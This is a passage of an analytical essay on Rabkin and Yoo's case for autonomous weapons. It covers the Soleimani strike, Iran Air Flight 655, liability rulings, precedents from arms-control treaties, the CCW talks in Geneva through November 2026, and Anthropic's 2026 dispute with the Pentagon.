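Lin-Greenberg's findings support both of Rabkin and Yoo's claims but do not show that war becomes rarer overall. Amer Alnajar, who reviewed the book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, objects that Lin-Greenberg never weighs "more frequent" against "less escalatory" to judge the effect on total violence. He also notes that the systematic case studies stop in May 2022, so they miss Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones. Cheap uncrewed weapons have made that already large war more violent.

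### Precise weapons and imprecise politics

In *Will Emerging Weapons Change the Law of War?*, Vitkowsky (2017) largely admires *Striking Power* but doubts that governments can control the effects of small uses of force as closely as Yoo's argument requires. He accepts that the new weapons are more precise but objects that Rabkin and Yoo assume the political effects will be just as precise. One government could intend an attack as a restrained signal, and the other could see it as the start of a war. He adds that a weaker but technically skilled enemy may acquire the same weapons, which could make the world less stable.

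A drone strike just over two years later showed what he meant. On 3 January 2020 an American Reaper killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad airport, hitting the cars its crew had aimed at. Five days later Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq, and more than 100 American troops suffered brain injuries. Within hours an Iranian air-defence crew, on alert for a counterattack, shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran and killed all 176 people aboard. Both governments then de-escalated, so the strike did not start a war, but no planner could have predicted its consequences from the accuracy of the Reaper's missiles.

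### Iran Air Flight 655

Rabkin and Yoo expect "a time-honored script" of outrage, investigation and reform to follow if a missile-defence system shot down an airliner. The obvious precedent is Iran Air Flight 655.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf and had crossed into Iranian waters. An Iranian Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, as Judge Stephen Reinhardt recounts in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). All 290 people aboard died, most of them Iranian and more than 60 of them children.

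Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked and had correctly recorded the airliner climbing. Members of the crew, under stress and already expecting an attack, told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. This finding supports Rabkin and Yoo's argument, because the crew misread correct data. But Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so an automatic system with the same radar might also have fired.

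Machines make this kind of mistake too. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had little time to question the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

Some of this did happen in 1988. Fogarty recommended clearer displays, and the Navy began a long research programme on how crews make decisions under stress. The investigation was less candid about the Navy's own conduct. Admiral William Crowe, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

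Nobody was punished. Fogarty recommended a letter of censure for one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci decided against it. In 1990 the ship's captain, Will Rogers, received the Legion of Merit for his time in command. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States did not admit legal liability but agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim.

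Rabkin and Yoo are therefore right that disasters can bring inquiry and reform, but their claim that "human beings will still be responsible" goes further. According to *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict*, they rely in the book on command responsibility, reasoning that people decide to deploy a weapon even when an algorithm picks the target. In criminal law, command responsibility makes commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It fits machines badly because a machine cannot commit a crime. A commander who recklessly deploys a faulty weapon could still be directly guilty, but one who uses an approved weapon as instructed probably would not be, however many people it killed by mistake.

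### Who can sue

The Flight 655 lawsuits also bear on the claim that the threat of being sued keeps makers careful. In an early case, relatives of four passengers sued the United States and 12 defence contractors that had supplied the *Vincennes* or its equipment. Judge A. Wallace Tashima dismissed the suit in *Nejad v. United States* (1989), partly because he thought courts should not review a military decision of this kind.

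In *Koohi*, other families accused the Navy of negligence and the makers of Aegis of defective design. The federal appeals court for the western states held that judges could hear the case but ruled against the families. Congress lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence but excludes claims arising from combat in wartime, and the court held that this exclusion covered the undeclared fighting in the Gulf. Reinhardt reasoned that the military in combat owes no duty of care to the people it attacks, even by mistake, and that suits against the weapon's makers would create such a duty indirectly.

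Makers have another protection that does not depend on combat. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* describes a 2019 ruling that this defence barred a claim against the makers of an Osprey aircraft that crashed after its engine took in sand during a landing attempt.

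The defence did not protect 3M from claims by American service members that its earplugs had failed to prevent their hearing loss, because the military had not set the earplugs' design. In 2023 the company agreed to pay about $6 billion. The defence might fail for autonomous weapons for a similar reason. If a company trains the targeting software and the Pentagon approves only its general performance, a court may find that the government never approved a precise design. That finding could help an American soldier injured in training, but under the reasoning in *Koohi* it would not help a foreign family whose relatives died in combat.

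Rabkin and Yoo's comparison with Tesla therefore fails for the people most likely to be victims. A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car can sue the manufacturer, and a jury can make it pay. The passengers' families in 1988 could not do this. The Pentagon can still refuse to buy a bad weapon, which gives makers a reason to improve it, but victims must then rely on the customer to protect them.

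### Hightower's reply

In *Would you trust John Yoo?*, Hightower quotes the op-ed's advice to "have more confidence" in legal and political safeguards and replies that Yoo himself violated them in his memo approving waterboarding. This attack on Yoo does not refute the op-ed, because its claims about robots are true or false regardless of who makes them. Rabkin made the same claims and had no part in the memo. Hightower offers no evidence about whether autonomous weapons would make war more or less likely.

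In his reply, he also argues, more convincingly, that safeguards depend on the officials who apply them. American law already prohibited torture in 2002, but government lawyers interpreted the prohibition so narrowly that they allowed waterboarding. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons leaves at least as much room for interpretation, since it requires "appropriate" human judgment and lets officials decide what is appropriate.

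The interrogation memos eventually led to outrage, investigation and reform, as Rabkin and Yoo would predict. The Justice Department withdrew the main one in 2004, and Congress tightened the rules on interrogation the next year. Holding individuals accountable was harder. José Padilla, an American whom the military had held without charge as an enemy combatant, sued Yoo personally over his treatment. In 2012 the same appeals court that had rejected the Flight 655 families' claims ruled that Yoo was immune, because the law had not been clear enough when he gave his advice.

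## Whether a ban could work, and the UN talks since 2017

Rabkin and Yoo make four arguments against a ban: arms control has a poor record, the technology has civilian as well as military uses, nobody could verify compliance, and the United States would lose its lead by holding back.

Rabkin and Yoo concede that rules on how armies fight have done better than bans. That concession applies to more treaties than it seems to, because some that people call bans are partly rules of this kind.

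### Lasers, gas and mines

In October 1995 the CCW states adopted a protocol on blinding lasers. It forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but does not forbid research or production. A Chinese company was already offering such a weapon for sale, and the US Army had been developing another, which the Pentagon cancelled that autumn. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that 111 states belonged to the protocol in May 2026. They include the United States, Russia and China.

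No army is confirmed to have blinded enemy troops with such a weapon on any scale since then, although the protocol does not provide for inspections. But armies gave up very little. They kept the lasers that measure range and guide bombs, and a soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him. A narrow ban can evidently hold without inspectors if few armies want the weapon.

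Chemical weapons are a harder test because armies had used them on a huge scale. The convention that bans them took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Members declared more than 70,000 tonnes, and the last of it was destroyed in July 2023, when the United States finished eliminating its stockpile. Some members have cheated. Syria joined in 2013, but its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Britain holds Russian military intelligence responsible for the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. The ban has made chemical attacks rare but has not ended them. It helped that gas had become a poor weapon against troops with masks and suits, so powerful armies could give it up and still expect to win.

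The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines has weakened because the mines remained useful. More than 160 countries joined, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, because they feared a Russian attack and could see how heavily Russia was mining Ukraine. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. That summer Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, which does not let a country at war withdraw until the war is over.

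Autonomous weapons look more like mines than blinding lasers, because armies want them, some will be cheap, and the strongest military powers oppose a treaty. Members would probably leave a total ban as soon as they felt threatened by a neighbour outside it. A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people would restrict countries less, but a country expecting an infantry assault might want exactly those weapons.

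None of the three treaties stopped anyone from inventing a weapon, so Rabkin and Yoo are right about innovation. But a treaty can do a lot of good after the invention. Their own example of a treaty failing is the nuclear bomb, which only nine governments have some eighty years after the first one, partly because most of the others promised in a treaty not to build it.

### Dual use and verification

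Chlorine purifies drinking water but can also kill people. The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates such chemicals by purpose. Members may not make or keep any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, but they may have it for peaceful purposes in suitable types and amounts. Governments could regulate software the same way. A rule against letting a machine choose human targets would not apply to self-driving cars, even if some of the code were identical. Dual use makes a ban harder to draft and easier to evade, but not impossible.

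The analogy fails because drones are harder to inspect than chemical plants. Chemical plants declare what they produce, and inspectors can visit and compare tonnages. With a drone, there may be nothing to count. Two drones could have the same airframe, camera, explosive and processor, even if only one waits for its operator to confirm the target. The difference may be a software setting, which the owner can change after inspectors leave. Rabkin and Yoo do not spell this out, but it is the best reason to believe their claim that a ban on military development would be "almost impossible to verify."

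The *Scientific American* editorial *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger* calls for a ban like those on chemical and biological weapons. The comparison with biological weapons should worry supporters of a ban. The 1972 convention on those weapons has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous bioweapons programme for most of the next two decades.

A rule on the use of autonomous weapons is easier to police than a ban on their development, because an attack leaves wreckage, victims and sometimes data. But an investigator with the remains of a drone may be unable to tell whether a person or the software picked the target, and the army that launched it would control the best records. Weak verification is also a problem for the rules Rabkin and Yoo prefer. They cite rules protecting civilians as relatively successful, though no inspectorate checks in advance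 that armies will obey the rule of distinction. If those rules can do some good without being verifiable, a lack of inspectors cannot by itself settle whether to restrict autonomous weapons.

### Whose advantage?

Rabkin and Yoo, with the United States in mind, expected the new weapons to favour countries with "the technical dynamism and the innovative drive to deploy them broadly." By April 2024, when the Hoover Institution published Yoo's *A Legal Framework for the Use of Drones in War*, the largest users of small attack drones were Ukraine and Russia. Ukrainian manufacturers made roughly two million drones that year, many of them quadcopters that cost a few hundred dollars and relied on Chinese parts. Russia was building its own version of Iran's Shahed, a long-range drone that destroys itself on impact. The Houthis in Yemen, the paramilitaries in Sudan and the rebels in Myanmar also had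 attack drones. In 2025 the American military unveiled a cheap drone modelled on the Shahed.

The United States has been catching up in cheap drones, in one case by copying Iran. The drones are weaker evidence about autonomy, since most of them have a human pilot or fly to coordinates a person entered beforehand. American companies could still lead in the software and chips that a machine needs to choose targets well, but the software may spread as the airframes did. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes autonomous weapons as already in use and "spreading fast".

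If weak states and armed groups can get the weapons cheaply, an effective ban would protect the United States as well as restrain it. But the low price also makes a ban less likely to work, because there are more people to watch and less evidence to find. Rabkin and Yoo are right that a treaty would handicap America if it obeyed and its enemies did not. They do not consider what America would gain if most of its enemies obeyed too.

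### Nine years in Geneva

After the cancelled session of August 2017, the expert group met that November and spent its early years mostly on principles. In 2019 the CCW states endorsed eleven of them, including one consistent with Rabkin and Yoo's position, that humans cannot transfer accountability to machines. In 2023 the states asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2025). In diplomacy, an instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding document.

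The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft and revised it. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Only 19 governments had backed a ban when the op-ed appeared, but agreeing to negotiate is a much smaller commitment than backing a ban.

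The group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, they call for a responsible human chain of command and suitable limits on the types of target, area and duration of an operation. Armies should be able to switch the weapons off where feasible, and should guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much. A weapon falls outside the definition if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. The ICRC objected that the group had mostly restated general principles and failed to agree on what to prohibit. It wanted bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

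Delegates could agree on conduct, at least in general terms, but could not agree on prohibiting weapons. This is close to what Rabkin and Yoo's concession would suggest.

On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, voted 163 to 5 to call on the CCW states to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among the nine states that abstained. At the CCW's review conference in Geneva the following month, a single objection could block any decision.

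Delegates arrived with incompatible plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed two years, as Magnus Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States preferred a non-binding text, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. Its working paper also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, which is essentially the op-ed's argument.

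| Plan | Text to write | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument, legal force undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda at the start. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the final night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, under the draft, the group was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". The Russians reportedly objected to both phrases, and delegates said the Russians had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three,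 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

### Collapse or step forward

Reports of the result differ. The talks were not the first UN talks on autonomous weapons, and they ended with a limited accord, but RTL Lëtzebuerg reported in the headline of *Genève* (2026) that the first such talks had ended without one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, welcomed "a significant step forward". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the ministry's statement beside a Swissinfo report that nearly 100 countries had favoured negotiating a binding ban.

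The mandate supports a modest version of the Swiss view. The expert group must now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument"; previously, it had to formulate elements of one. It must specify how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and how armies should implement it, and consider whether that law needs developing. The group will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. It will then recommend a legal form for the text, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol, but it doesn't have to recommend a protocol.

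Thöni told reporters that the process should work out which weapons the law forbids and which it only regulates, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The mandate allows this, but Russia had just helped to remove the words that would have required it. The group now has a text to draft and a date for it. Løvold concludes that the United States and Russia each kept a veto over any binding rule, which is right within the CCW.

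Rabkin and Yoo doubted that arms control could "begin to deal with the problem", and nine years of talks without a binding rule are consistent with their pessimism. The talks give less support to their reasons, which were that the technology also has civilian uses and that compliance would be hard to verify, because negotiations never got far enough to test an inspection system. Governments that have or want the weapons declined to negotiate. The op-ed had urged Washington to protect its advantage in this way, so the American refusal doesn't prove that the weapons are uncontrollable.

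Deadlock in the CCW does not show that a treaty made elsewhere would fail. In 1996 the same forum, under the same consensus rule, could agree only to tighten an existing protocol on landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban outside the CCW. They signed one in December 1997, but the biggest military powers did not join.

Japan argued the opposite in 2024, saying that effective rules need the participation of countries with advanced technology and that it preferred to keep the talks in the CCW. 日本時事新聞 adds that a protocol without Japan's neighbours would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs. A treaty among willing countries could still set a standard, restrain its members' exports and make some uses embarrassing for countries outside it. But the withdrawals of 2025 suggest that it would be weakest on the borders where armies most want the weapons.

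### What technology companies fear

Rabkin and Yoo suggest a commercial motive for the opposition, writing that technology executives "may worry that consumers will come to associate their products with war." They offer no evidence that this worry motivated the founders who signed the open letter.

Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, gave a different reason in its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current AI was too unreliable for such weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk. But he also said the weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable. Anthropic was already supplying Claude for classified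 military work, so it was plainly willing to have some association with war. Its stated reasons may not have been its only ones, however, and the dispute also brought it many new users. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' use of its products, and Anthropic sued in two courts. As of April 2026, the results conflicted. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another statute while it considered the case. Neither ruling finally decided whether the government had acted lawfully.
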